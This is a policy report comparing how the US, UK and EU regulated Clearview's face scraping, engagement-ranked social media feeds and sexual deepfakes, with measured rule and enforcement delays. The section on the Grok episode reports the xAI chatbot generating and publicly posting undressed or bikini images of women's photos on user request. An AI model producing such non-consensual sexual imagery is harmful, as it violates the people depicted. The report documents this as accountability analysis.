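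Clearview received permission to appeal on 19 December 2025, and the Court of Appeal heard the case from 19 to 21 October 2026. No judgment had been reported by early December. Clearview denies that it monitors behaviour and says that having to delete data could end its business (Burt, 2026, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*). Rijo (2026), in *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*, describes its two other arguments, drawing on a court filing by Privacy International, a charity supporting the regulator. Clearview disputes that its processing is related to monitoring by its customers. It also argues that such work falls outside UK data protection law when the customers are foreign states. The charity says this last argument cannot help Clearview if the judges find that the company itself monitors people.

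So far, the case has concerned only whether the ICO had the power to act. If the ICO wins, the case goes back to the First-tier Tribunal, which would consider Clearview's challenge to the fine and the deletion order themselves. The courts have not yet considered that challenge, more than four years after the fine.

### What the EU's scraping ban adds

The EU's AI Act has banned one part of Clearview's method since 2 February 2025. It prohibits the sale and use of AI systems that build or expand facial recognition databases by untargeted scraping of faces from the internet or CCTV. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, compared with €20 million or 4% under the GDPR. Counting from January 2020, the rule delay was about five years.

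The ban makes the law clearer. Under the GDPR, regulators must examine whether a company has a legal basis for using people's data, but the AI Act prohibits this kind of scraping outright. That should deter European start-ups from copying Clearview and make it harder for European police to claim that such a system might be lawful.

The AI Act may do less about Clearview itself. It covers foreign companies if they put a system on the EU market or if people use its output in the EU. A company that scrapes European faces to sell searches to American police could argue that it does neither. The GDPR applies to foreign companies that monitor people in the EU, so it may cover Clearview more easily than the newer law. Even if the AI Act's ban applies, regulators would still have to collect the fine.

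As of early December 2026, there were no reports of a sanction under the ban, so the enforcement delay stood at 22 months. The ban may be deterring companies from scraping in Europe, or regulators may not be enforcing it. It is difficult to tell which until someone investigates a suspected violation.

### Clearview in American courts

The Illinois Act changed Clearview's business more than the European fines did. The ACLU sued Clearview under the Act in 2020 and settled in May 2022. Clearview accepted a permanent injunction against giving private parties access to its database unless it complies with the Act, and it had to let Illinois residents opt out. Since the settlement, if not earlier, its only customers have been government agencies and their contractors.

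Getting money from Clearview has been much harder. In a separate group of lawsuits, a former judge acting as mediator concluded that the company could not pay a judgment "in the tens, never mind the hundreds, of millions of dollars". The lawyers instead agreed to give the people in the database the equivalent of a 23% stake in Clearview, which would pay out if the company went public or another firm bought it. At an estimated valuation of $225 million, that stake was worth about $52 million. A court-appointed official could instead demand 17% of the company's revenue since the settlement's approval.

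Critics objected that the victims would profit only if the business they were suing over did well. Biometric Update's *No end in sight for Clearview’s US biometric data privacy lawsuits* reports that the attorneys general of 24 states and the District of Columbia opposed the settlement. On 13 July 2026 the appeals court overturned the settlement's approval for a different reason. Nobody had separately represented the people who would receive only one share each, while Illinois residents would have received ten and residents of California, New York and Virginia five.

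The court said it could not tell whether those ratios were fair, but it thought the claims differed in strength. People in Illinois could rely on a statute about biometric data. Most other Americans in the case had only a claim of unjust enrichment, an older and more general argument that Clearview had profited unfairly at their expense. Hamilton called that claim speculative and noted that the objectors had identified no statute that Clearview's current practices clearly violated. He also recorded the lower court's view that the database had helped solve crimes and clear innocent people, and said legislatures should weigh such benefits against the risks.

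### A missing rule and an unenforceable one

Clearview can keep people's faces in its database without their consent both in Europe and in American states that have no biometric law. State legislatures can solve the problem by passing one. Europe already has a rule, but its regulators cannot enforce it against Clearview. The EU passed another law in 2024 and still has the problem, because its regulators need a way to force the company to comply, such as seizing its assets, fining its customers or arresting its managers.

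Clearview's behaviour in the United States supports this explanation. When new biometric privacy laws required it, the company either extended its opt-out to other states, including California and Virginia, or stopped doing business there. It has adapted to specific laws where courts can easily reach it. Location could explain most of the difference from Europe, so the contrast does not prove that specific laws work better than general ones. American help in collecting the fines might not solve Europe's problem either, because they total about €100 million, a large share of what Clearview was worth in 2024, and the company could go bankrupt before paying.

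The timing of the rules explains little of Europe's failure. The GDPR was in force before the public had heard of Clearview, and even an earlier ban on scraping would have been just as hard to enforce against a company in New York. An early rule might still have made investors and customers more wary of the company before it had billions of photos, but there is no direct evidence for this.

### Federal immigration officers

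The Illinois Act regulates private entities but leaves a large gap by exempting state and local agencies and the contractors working for them. Clearview's remaining business is with government. In September 2025 Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal agency that arrests and deports people, signed a contract with the company, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE launches new facial recognition app to identify people*.

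ICE also uses Mobile Fortify, an app that the Department of Homeland Security launched in spring 2025. An agent points a phone at someone's face or fingerprint, and the app searches government records for the person's identity and citizenship or immigration status, according to the House Homeland Security Committee Democrats' *Mobile Fortify Fact Sheet*. Bloomberg's *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026) reports that those records contain more than 1.2 billion face images. WIRED's *ICE and CBP’s Face-Recognition App Can’t Actually Verify Who People Are* gives an estimate that ICE has used the app more than 100,000 times, on citizens as well as immigrants. It also reports that the app's design is not suited to reliably identifying people in the street.

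One of the systems behind the app is the Traveler Verification Service, which border officers use to check travellers. At an airport, a passport or passenger list can narrow the search to a few faces. An agent on a street may have only the person's face, and then has to search a much larger database, which raises the risk of false matches.

In November 2025 a coalition led by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2025) asked ICE to stop using the app. It cited a government document indicating that people cannot opt out and that the agency keeps the data for 15 years, even for citizens. *Black Migrants Bear Brunt of ICE's Facial Recognition Push* (Gurmu, Opoti and Mohamed, 2026) describes the app's use in a 2026 immigration operation in Minnesota that led to an estimated 4,000 arrests. Agents do not know people's immigration status when they first meet them, so they collect information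 from citizens too. The three writers oppose the technology, but there is also evidence from Oregon that it affects arrests. Testimony and court findings there indicated that a facial recognition tool helped drive street arrests in late 2025, according to Biometric Update's *ICE surveillance app comes under scrutiny in Oregon court fight*.

Illinois has also challenged the app in court, as Biometric Update's *Lawsuit casts new light on ICE, CBP’s expanding biometric, visual surveillance dragnet* describes. Illinois cannot use its own biometric law, the best known in the country, against ICE because the law covers only private entities.

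No federal statute specifically governs how agencies use face recognition. The Constitution and general privacy law still apply, and the Department of Homeland Security used to have stricter privacy rules, but WIRED reports that the department approved the Mobile Fortify app only after abandoning them. An agency can drop an internal policy without asking Congress, which is a good reason not to count such policies as binding. The rule delay is more than a year and a half if counted from the app's launch, and more than eight years if counted from September 2018, when border officials announced face recognition at ports of entry.

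On 25 September 2026 five members of Congress reintroduced the Facial Recognition and Biometric Technology Moratorium Act. It would stop federal agencies from acquiring or using facial recognition and other biometric systems (Mills, *Facial Recognition Moratorium Act Reintroduced*, 2026; IANS, *US Congresswoman reintroduces bill to curb federal use of facial recognition*, 2026). States would need matching bans to qualify for certain federal grants. Agencies could use the systems again only if Congress explicitly authorised it (Kimery, *US lawmakers revive broader federal biometric surveillance moratorium*, 2026). This would put the burden of proof on the agencies, as the precautionary principle recommends.

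Such a law should be easier to enforce than Europe's fines against Clearview, since American courts have jurisdiction over American agencies. Passing it is the harder part, because all five sponsors are Democrats and the bill will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless both chambers approve it first.

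## Recommender algorithms in the United States and the European Union

Far more people have used feeds chosen by recommender algorithms than have walked past a police camera, and the algorithms went longer without a law written for them. The EU's rules for the feeds of the largest platforms began to apply in August 2023. The United States has no federal law on how feeds rank posts, and companies are challenging the state laws in court.

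### How a feed ranks posts

When someone opens a social media app, the software first gathers posts from accounts the person follows and, on most platforms, posts from other accounts that similar users liked. A model trained on past behaviour then estimates how likely the person is to take actions such as liking a post, replying to it or watching a video to the end. The company gives each action a weight. For each post, the software multiplies the probability of each action by its weight and adds up the results. It puts the posts with the highest totals at the top.

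In spring 2023, Twitter, now X, published the weights its algorithm gave to users' predicted reactions when ranking posts. A like counted for 0.5, a reply for 13.5 and a report to moderators for minus 369. The calculation did not include whether users would be glad to have seen a post. Suppose a user has a 10% chance of liking a friend's holiday photo and a 0.5% chance of replying to it. The photo scores about 0.12. If the same user has a 4% chance of liking a political insult and a 3% chance of replying, the insult scores about 0.43 and appears well above the photo.

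### When ranked feeds reached the public

Facebook launched its News Feed in September 2006, when it had roughly ten million users and ranked posts only crudely. In October 2009 it began showing by default a feed of posts selected by predicted interest to more than 300 million people, so that is the best date for mass deployment. YouTube changed its recommendations in March 2012 to favour videos that people would watch for longer. TikTok, whose "For You" feed depends little on whom a user follows, reached a large Western audience in August 2018, when it absorbed the app Musical.ly.

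The choice between these dates changes the rule delay by up to 12 years. The table gives each delay to the nearest half year.

| Clock starts at | EU rules (August 2023) | California's law (January 2025) | New York's rules (January 2027) |
|---|---|---|---|
| News Feed launches (September 2006) | 17 years | 18.5 years | 20.5 years |
| Ranked feed becomes Facebook's default (October 2009) | 14 years | 15 years | 17.5 years |
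| YouTube favours watch time (March 2012) | 11.5 years | 13 years | 15 years |
| TikTok absorbs Musical.ly (August 2018) | 5 years | 6.5 years | 8.5 years |

The 2009 date is the better starting point for measuring how long lawmakers waited, because TikTok refined a technique that already reached hundreds of millions of people. The last row is a fair measure for readers concerned only with TikTok. China's rules on recommendation algorithms took effect in March 2022, about a year and a half before the EU's.

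### Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, an early US law that affected feeds, protected the platforms. It bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of what someone else posts, and it overrides conflicting state laws. In 1995, a New York court had ruled that a company that moderated its message boards could be liable for a defamatory post it had missed, and Congress wanted to remove that penalty for moderating.

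Congress passed Section 230 in 1996, before social media platforms ranked posts by predicted engagement. In *Force v. Facebook* (2019), however, a federal appeals court in New York held that recommending other people's posts was part of publishing them, so Section 230 also covered the recommendation algorithm. The Supreme Court took up the question in *Gonzalez v. Google* but decided the case in 2023 without answering it.

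Section 230 made general law a much weaker check on recommender algorithms than on facial recognition. Edward Bridges could take South Wales Police to court under human rights and data protection law, whereas Americans who blamed a feed for harming them often lost before a trial could begin. Section 230 also complicates the idea that regulating early prevents entrenchment, because it came early and the industry developed around it.

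Lawyers eventually got around Section 230 by suing over the design of the product. The New Mexico Department of Justice says its case against Meta relies on the company's own conduct rather than its moderation of content. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, said that Section 230 can be a defence to liability but does not make a company immune from being sued, according to Law360's *Meta Loses Appeal Days Before Social Media Trial Begins*. The difference matters because a case that reaches trial exposes internal documents and puts executives on the witness stand.

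### Whether a ranked feed is speech

The First Amendment limits how legislators can regulate feeds. In 2021 Florida and Texas passed laws restricting platforms' power to remove or demote posts. The Supreme Court sent both cases back to lower courts in *Moody v. NetChoice* in July 2024, but the majority said that a platform is expressing itself when it applies its own standards to decide what appears in a feed. The majority did not decide whether this also applies to a feed that responds only to how users behave.

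California has relied on that opening. Its law, SB 976, bars platforms from giving minors feeds based on their past behaviour unless a parent consents. It also limits a minor's feed to an hour a day by default (Stanciuc, *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law*, 2026). NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, sued in November 2024. Techdirt's *NetChoice Sues California Once Again To Block Its Misguided ‘Social Media Addiction’* (2024) gives a sympathetic account of the suit. The law took effect on 1 January 2025, but court orders blocked the restriction on feeds for most of that year. After NetChoice largely lost on appeal, Meta, Google and TikTok brought their own cases.

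On 5 August 2026 Judge Edward Davila refused to block the law. He accepted that moderation can be expressive, since a company that bars posts about self-harm is making a value judgement. But he wrote that a personalised feed is "merely a mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived interests". A platform shows a user cat videos because a model predicts that the user will watch them, whether or not anyone at the company has an opinion about cats.

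The distinction is persuasive for a formula like Twitter's, where the weights reward activity. It is harder to apply to a working feed, because companies also use ranking to demote posts they consider harmful or misleading, and both kinds of decision affect the same list. Platforms that defend a feed as their own speech may also lose the protection of Section 230, since that law covers only what other people say. In August 2024, a federal appeals court in Philadelphia reasoned this way in *Anderson v. TikTok*, a case about a ten-year-old girl who died after the app recommended a "blackout challenge" video. Other courts have disagreed.

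Civil liberties groups have a better argument than the companies. The Electronic Frontier Foundation argues in *California's "Addictive Feeds" Law Violates Teens' First Amendment Rights* (Mackey, 2026) that the law infringes teenagers' own right to receive recommended posts from other users. Calling the algorithm a mirror does not answer this argument, because the posts are still people's speech. California could reply that teenagers can still search for anything and follow anyone, so they lose a way of finding posts but not access to them.

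Meta told a court in late August that without quick relief it would have to "fundamentally transform its services" (MediaPost's *Platforms Petition Court To Block Kids Recommendation Restrictions*, 2026). Within days, Davila refused to pause the law a second time (Law360's *Social Media Giants Denied Pause Of Calif. Kids Algorithm Law*). Until 2027, the law applies only where a platform actually knows that a user is a minor. Companies must start assessing users' ages in 2027. In September, California's governor signed a further law barring personalised accounts with addictive features for teenagers (Law360's *Calif. Enacts Laws To Curb Addictive Feeds, AI Risks For Kids*).

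New York's SAFE for Kids Act works in a similar way but has taken longer. The governor signed it in June 2024, and the attorney general published the detailed rules in July 2026 (Vielkind, 2026, *NY social media users face age authentication requirement starting in January*). From 25 January 2027, a platform must establish that a user is an adult, or get a parent's consent, before showing a feed personalised with information about the user or device. Feeds of accounts a child follows can be exempt. On 23 November 2026, NetChoice asked a federal court to block enforcement, arguing that the state is interfering with how platforms arrange speech and that age checks burden adults (*NetChoice sues to block New York’s social media feed rules before January*, 2026).

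Courts have become more willing to accept such laws. In June 2026 another appeals court, the Sixth Circuit, sided with Ohio over its law restricting minors' use of social media. In Techdirt, Mike Masnick called the ruling a moral panic and said the court had ignored substantial evidence that the issue is more complicated.

### The trials of 2026

While the state feed laws were in court, juries and judges began to decide cases under general law. On 25 March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube had harmed a child (Common Dreams, *'Earthquake for Big Tech'*, 2026). The plaintiff, now a young woman, said she had become addicted to the platforms. The trial judge upheld the $6 million verdict (Law360, *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*), and Meta appealed in July (AP, 2026).

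The New Mexico Courts' *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) describes the two phases of the state's case against Meta. In the first, a jury found 75,000 violations of the state's consumer protection law and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, a total of $375 million, as PPC Land explains. In the second, Judge Bryan Biedscheid ruled in August that Facebook and Instagram were a public nuisance, an old legal category used for things like pollution. He ordered Meta to pay another $567 million, most of it for treating young people.

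The New Mexico judge also ordered Meta to change its platforms, including a limit of 90 hours a month for users under 18 and hidden "like" counts. But he did not restrict algorithmic recommendations, autoplay or infinite scroll. *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* (Huamani and Schuettler, 2026) reports that he thought it would be unfair to restrict only Meta, because competitors use those features too. In a passage reproduced by Tech Policy Press, he wrote that regulating features found across the industry would "require legislative or executive branch action", and that a court order might conflict with the First Amendment and Section 230. Meta said it would appeal.

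In the largest case, four states took Meta to trial in Oakland, California, accusing it of deliberately designing addictive features and hiding the harm. On 26 August, Meta agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion to 52 attorneys general without admitting wrongdoing (Bansal and Hendrix, *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*, 2026). That maximum is about a month of Meta's 2025 revenue. A separate agreement with Texas raises the possible total to about $18 billion (AEI, *Meta’s Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception*, 2026).

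*Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay, 2026) lists the changes Meta agreed to make, including a hard cap on daily use, no push notifications during school hours, stronger age checks and limits on content about eating disorders. These could reduce the time teenagers spend on a feed and change some of what they see, but none would stop Meta ranking posts by predicted engagement. General law produced far more money than any feed statute has, but it left this central design in place. A good reason for this, given in the New Mexico judgment, is that a court can rule only on the company before it.

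### The Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act, adopted in October 2022, applies to the whole industry. Its strictest duties cover services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and the first 19 of these had to comply from late August 2023.

| Duty | What the largest platforms must do | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Disclose ranking criteria | State the main criteria behind recommendations, why they matter and how users can change them | August 2023 |
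| Offer a feed without profiling | Provide at least one option that does not use personal data to predict a user's interests | August 2023 |
| Assess systemic risks | Examine risks such as harm to mental health each year, and take reasonable steps to reduce them | August 2023 |
| Share public data | Let qualified researchers study publicly accessible data | August 2023 |
| Share internal data | Give researchers approved by national regulators access to non-public data | October 2025 |

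Since February 2024, the EU's Digital Services Act has required smaller platforms, except those run by the smallest firms, to disclose their ranking criteria. The law allows ranking by engagement but requires the largest platforms to assess the harm their systems might cause. The European Commission can fine them up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover if they fail to address it.

The Commission's first binding result came in August 2024, when TikTok agreed to withdraw a programme that rewarded people in the EU for watching videos. The commitment addressed addictive design but left the feed unchanged. A court in Amsterdam went further in October 2025, in a case brought by the digital rights group Bits of Freedom. Facebook and Instagram offered a feed without profiling but made it hard to find and switched users back to the default. The court ordered Meta to make the option easy to reach and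 to keep the setting once a Dutch user had chosen it. Meta said it would appeal. The enforcement delay for feeds, measured to that order, was a little over two years.

The Commission opened its investigation of TikTok in February 2024 but did not address engagement ranking until 2026. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, reports that the Commission provisionally found, two years into the investigation, that features such as infinite scroll could push people into "autopilot mode". It issued findings on the protection of minors in July and on the algorithm on 6 November. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes a "rabbit hole" effect in which the more a user interacts with videos about sadness, isolation or body image, the more of them the feed recommends.

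The Commission accuses TikTok of both assessing this risk inadequately and failing to reduce it (Isola, 2026, *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*). Regulators want TikTok to change its ranking formula so that it stops relying on viewing time and gives more weight to preferences that users state explicitly (Chan, 2026, *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*). They consider TikTok's "not interested" button ineffective. TikTok calls the findings "fundamentally inaccurate" and can respond before a final decision.

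*EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (Martin, 2026) reports that officials said this was the first time EU regulators had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based ranking and, to their knowledge, the first such challenge anywhere. The officials also said TikTok's own risk assessments had identified some of the problems. The duty to write those assessments therefore seems to have helped regulators build a case, though it did not lead TikTok to fix its feed to their satisfaction. More than three years after the rules began to apply, the Commission has not fined any platform for how it ranks posts.

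### What researchers learned by waiting

The usual argument for waiting to regulate is that lawmakers will learn from experience which harms are real. The best test of this argument is a set of experiments that randomly changed people's feeds.

The largest experiment took place on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 American election. For three months, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues gave some users a chronological feed and left others with the ranked one. *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior in an Election Campaign?*, published in 2023, reports the results for 23,391 people on Facebook and 21,373 on Instagram. The chronological feed reduced time on Facebook by about a fifth. It cut uncivil posts in the feed by almost half but increased posts from untrustworthy sources by about 69%. It had no significant effect on polarisation or political knowledge.

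A companion study by Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), *Like-Minded Sources on Facebook Are Prevalent but Not Polarizing*, reduced the share of posts from politically like-minded sources from about 54% to 36% for some of its 23,377 participants. It too found no measurable change in attitudes, and its estimates were precise enough to rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more. This is strong evidence against the claim that a few months of ranking radicalises ordinary users. However, Bagchi and colleagues noted in 2024 that Meta had introduced emergency changes to its ranking around the election to limit misinformation, so the standard feed in these studies may not have been typical.

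Studies on X have found more of an effect. In 2025 Milli and colleagues compared what the algorithm showed 806 users with what they would have seen in chronological order. Of the political posts the algorithm chose, 62% expressed anger, against 52% in the chronological feed, and users did not prefer the political posts it chose. Also in 2025, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues reported using a browser extension to move hostile partisan posts up or down the feeds of 1,256 people for ten days during the 2024 campaign. Participants' feelings towards the opposing party changed by about two points on a 100-point scale. This is a small effect, but it took only ten days, and the researchers compared it to about three years of change in the American public.

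In 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues assigned 4,965 American users of X to a ranked or chronological feed for seven weeks (*The Political Effects of X's Feed Algorithm*, 2026). People who moved from the chronological feed to the ranked one became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans emphasise, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president favourably. Moving people in the other direction had no comparable effect. The algorithm had led users to follow conservative activists, and users kept following those accounts after the algorithm was switched off.

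If feeds on other platforms work the same way, the Facebook results show only what happens when people leave a ranked feed after years of using it, which may differ from what happened when they first got it. By 2020 there was hardly anyone left who hadn't used a ranked feed, so waiting to regulate had made the effects of introducing one harder to measure. Waiting may also have weakened the EU's remedy, since a feed without profiling still contains the accounts that someone followed because of the algorithm.

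These experiments studied adults and politics, while the California and New York laws are mainly meant to protect children's mental health. After more than 15 years of ranked feeds, legislators still had to act without a good experiment on teenagers. Sonia Livingstone, a researcher at the London School of Economics, told Huamani and Schuettler that it remains unclear which features harm children most. She expects the evidence on each feature alone to look weak because the features work together.

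### Who could see inside the platforms

The companies learned a great deal about their platforms, but they decided what to publish. They test changes to their feeds on users all the time, and newspaper reports in 2021, based on leaked documents, revealed that Meta knew Instagram could harm some teenage girls' mental health and body image. For the 2020 election studies, academics needed Meta to change people's feeds and process the data. Michael Wagner, whom the project appointed to observe its work, judged the research rigorous but called the arrangement "independence by permission" and did not recommend it as a model.

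Companies could also withdraw that permission. Twitter ended free access to its data in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that researchers used to track popular posts, in August 2024. Researchers ran the experiments on X without the company's help by asking volunteers to change a setting or install an extension. Outsiders can study some questions that way, but they cannot see how the company's model scored each post or what its internal tests found.

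The EU's data rules should eventually help, although platforms have resisted them. In October 2025 the Commission provisionally found Meta and TikTok in breach of their duty to give researchers access to public data, and in December it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing such access. Access to internal data began only in October 2025, because the EU first had to write detailed rules for it. That was two years after the law's main duties began, although access to internal data is the duty most likely to show whether the others work.

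Sharing user data with researchers carries a real risk. In the Cambridge Analytica scandal, a political consultancy used data that an academic's app had collected on as many as 87 million Facebook users. Secure access for vetted researchers reduces that risk. Lawmakers could have required such access in 2009, when a comparison group still existed, without first having proof that feeds were harmful.

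## Deepfakes in the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union

Some US states passed laws against deepfakes within two years of the first ones appearing online. Neither the EU nor any state regulated recommender algorithms nearly as quickly. The earliest laws on sexual deepfakes punished people who shared them. A US requirement for websites to remove the images came more than eight years after the first deepfakes appeared, and the EU's ban on the tools that make them began to apply only on 2 December 2026.

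### Face swaps and undressing apps

In late 2017 a Reddit user who called himself "deepfakes" began posting pornographic videos in which he had replaced the performers' faces with those of famous actresses. The usual method of swapping faces trains a neural network with one encoder and two decoders. The encoder learns to reduce a picture of the performer or the actress to a compact description of her pose and expression, and each decoder learns to turn such descriptions back into one of the two women's faces. Sending the performer's face through the encoder and then the actress's decoder produces the actress's face with the performer's expression.

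This took hundreds of pictures of each face, so most of the early victims were celebrities. Undressing apps, or nudifiers, need only one photo, so anyone with a photo online could become a target. The software typically marks out the clothing, and an image generator fills that area with a plausible naked body. An app called DeepNude did this in June 2019. Its creator withdrew it within days of the first press coverage, but others soon copied the idea.

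The table measures time from December 2017, to the nearest half year. That date is slightly early for mass deployment because the first videos required some technical skill, but a free program automated the work a month later, and Reddit's deepfake forum had about 90,000 members when the company closed it in February 2018.

| Target | Rule | Applies from | Rule delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who share | Virginia's offence | July 2019 | 1.5 years |
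| People who share | Offence in England and Wales | January 2024 | 6 years |
| People who create | Offence in England and Wales | February 2026 | 8 years |
| Platforms | US duty to remove images within 48 hours | May 2026 | 8.5 years |
| Toolmakers | Minnesota's ban, paused since October | August 2026 | 8.5 years |
| Toolmakers | EU ban | December 2026 | 9 years |

For toolmakers, the release of DeepNude is also a reasonable starting point, and would make the EU's delay about seven and a half years.

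### People who make or share sexual deepfakes

Virginia acted quickly because it already had a law against sharing intimate pictures to harass someone. Legislators added "falsely created" images to it, with a maximum sentence of a year in jail. California followed in January 2020 by giving victims a right to sue.

England and Wales also had a law on intimate images, passed in 2015, but it excluded pictures that were sexual only because someone had altered them, so prosecutors could not use it against a typical deepfake. The Online Safety Act 2023 created a new sharing offence that covers deepfakes and has applied since 31 January 2024. Making a sexual deepfake of an adult without sharing it remained legal for another two years. Parliament passed a law against creating one, or asking someone else to, in June 2025, but ministers did not bring it into force until February 2026, just after a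 scandal over the chatbot Grok.

A directive adopted in 2024 gives EU countries until June 2027 to make it a crime to share sexual deepfakes with the public. It requires them to punish this only where it is likely to cause serious harm. Each country can decide whether to punish someone who makes a deepfake and keeps it.

Criminal offences can deter a classmate or former partner, whom the victim can often identify. They are much less effective against an anonymous account abroad, and a conviction does not remove the image from the internet.

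### Platforms and the TAKE IT DOWN Act

In the United States, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, made it a federal crime to publish intimate images of someone without consent, whether real or AI-made. It also requires platforms to remove such images, but gave them a year to prepare, according to JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 ‘nudify’ websites to comply* (2026). Since 19 May 2026, platforms must offer a way to request removal, and must take down an image and any identical copies they know of within 48 hours of a valid request. The duty covers most websites and apps that host users' posts, and the penalty is $53,088 per violation, according to the law firm Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026).

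The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces this duty, opened a website for complaints. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said in an FTC announcement (2026) that "in the age of AI, anyone can be targeted". The agency also sent warning letters to 12 companies offering nudifiers, but wrote that the letters were not formal findings of a violation. In September it was still inviting victims to report platforms (FTC, *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images*, 2026). As of early December, no lawsuit or fine under the removal duty had been reported, so the enforcement delay stood at more than six months.

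The letters show that the Act does little about the tools themselves. The FTC told the companies that they appeared to be breaking the law because they gave victims no way to request removal. A company that runs a nudifier could fix that by adding a form to its website and still make the images.

The Act may also lead platforms to remove too much. A platform faces a large penalty for failing to remove material the Act covers, but none for removing lawful material in good faith, and the Act gives the person who posted it no procedure for appealing. A cautious company will therefore remove almost anything someone reports, including a newsworthy photograph. It is too early to know how often this happens.

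*Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) reports that Britain has enacted a 48-hour rule too, while EU law sets no fixed deadline. British ministers also wanted platforms to automatically block re-uploads of flagged images, and internet providers to block sites that refuse to comply, according to Digital Watch's *Italy orders Amazon to stop processing sensitive employee data after privacy ruling*. These measures would help because rules based on individual requests leave victims to keep searching for copies.

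### The Grok episode

In late December 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI added image editing to Grok, its chatbot on the social network X. Users began replying to women's photos with requests to undress them or put them in bikinis, and Grok posted the results publicly. Users of most nudifiers make an image on one site and share it on another, but Grok made and posted images on the same platform, which had hundreds of millions of users.

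Investigations of X followed almost immediately. Seck and Maier (2026) called the scandal an opportunity to test existing EU law in *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification, But Key Challenges Remain*. The Digital Services Act and the GDPR both applied, but neither specifically prohibited offering such a tool. X blamed users for what they had asked Grok to do, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Sexualized images on X*.

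Grok is believed to have generated three million sexualised images, according to Sumsub's *EU Plans Prohibition of AI Nudification Tools After Grok Scandal* (2026). That matches an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, which scaled up results from a random sample of 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images Grok had posted over 11 days. The sample was large enough to estimate precisely what the pictures showed. But the group counted people in swimwear and underwear as well as nudity, and it could not see users' requests, so some of the people may have been invented or have consented. Three million is therefore not a count of victims, though even a small fraction of it would be a very large number of people for 11 days. If Euronews (2026) relied on this estimate, it went too far in describing millions of "sexually explicit" images made without consent.

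Euronews reports 705 million downloads of "deepfake porn apps" without giving a method. The same caution applies to this figure, since downloads do not show how many people used an app to digitally undress someone.

### Why toolmakers came last

Lawmakers had known about nudifiers for years. DeepNude, one such app, made headlines in 2019. The same year Deeptrace, a company that tracked deepfakes, counted 14,678 deepfake videos online and found that 96% were pornographic.

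The delay arose partly because lawmakers could punish people who share images with a small change to existing law, as in Virginia, while regulating software raised harder questions. A general image editor has many lawful uses, and its maker may not know what a customer will do with it. In the United States, a ban on software that produces pictures also invites a First Amendment challenge. Many nudifiers were small and operated from places where regulators would struggle to reach them, so a ban seemed less worthwhile.

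The EU's original AI Act, adopted in 2024, required labels on deepfakes rather than banning them. Michael McNamara, one of the European Parliament's negotiators, told Euronews that there "was perceived to be a lacuna in the law". The Parliament filled it by adding a ban on nudification tools to the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the AI Act that the Commission had proposed on 19 November 2025, weeks before the Grok scandal. According to ComplexDiscovery's *EU rewrites the AI Act's clock and bans nudification tools* (2026), the package entered into force on 27 July 2026. Companies then had until 2 December to adapt.

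Grok probably explains the timing of the EU ban better than any change in the technology. Koever (2026) notes in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* that nudifiers had caused scandals for years, but that Grok drew the most public attention. Grok also gave lawmakers a large, identifiable company to regulate. The ban came just over 11 months after Grok's new editing feature appeared, so the EU could act quickly once it wanted to.

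### What the EU ban covers

The ban applies to AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of the person in sexually explicit activities, without explicit consent. It also covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, sets out two ways in which a provider can break it:

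- The system's intended purpose is to make such material.
- The material is a foreseeable and reproducible result of how the system works, without significant technical modification, and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards to prevent it and to correct misuse.

Under the second test, the ban also covers general chatbots such as Grok. A company can still offer an image generator that occasionally produces a forbidden picture if its safeguards are adequate. Organisations using someone else's system break the ban only if they use it for the purpose of making such material.

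The maximum fine is the same as for scraping faces, €35 million or 7% of turnover, but for small and medium-sized companies it is whichever is lower. A nudifier with a turnover of €1 million would face a fine of at most €70,000, which its owners might treat as a cost of doing business. An order to shut down would matter more to them, if a regulator could enforce it.

National authorities are responsible for that. Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, received more than 40 new posts for its work on the AI Act, Koever reports. The Commission is consulting until 8 January 2027 on draft guidelines for the ban, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026). Companies therefore had to comply before they could read the final guidance on what counts as an adequate safeguard.

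### The first days of the ban

Mantzarlis (2026), in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*, found that nine of the ten most visited nudifier sites still opened in Germany and Italy on the morning the ban took effect. The ten had received 6.3 million visits from the EU in October. The investigation tested ten sites with a photorealistic AI-generated picture to avoid using a real person's photo. None rejected the picture because of its content, eight started undressing it without payment, and six displayed a nude result for free.

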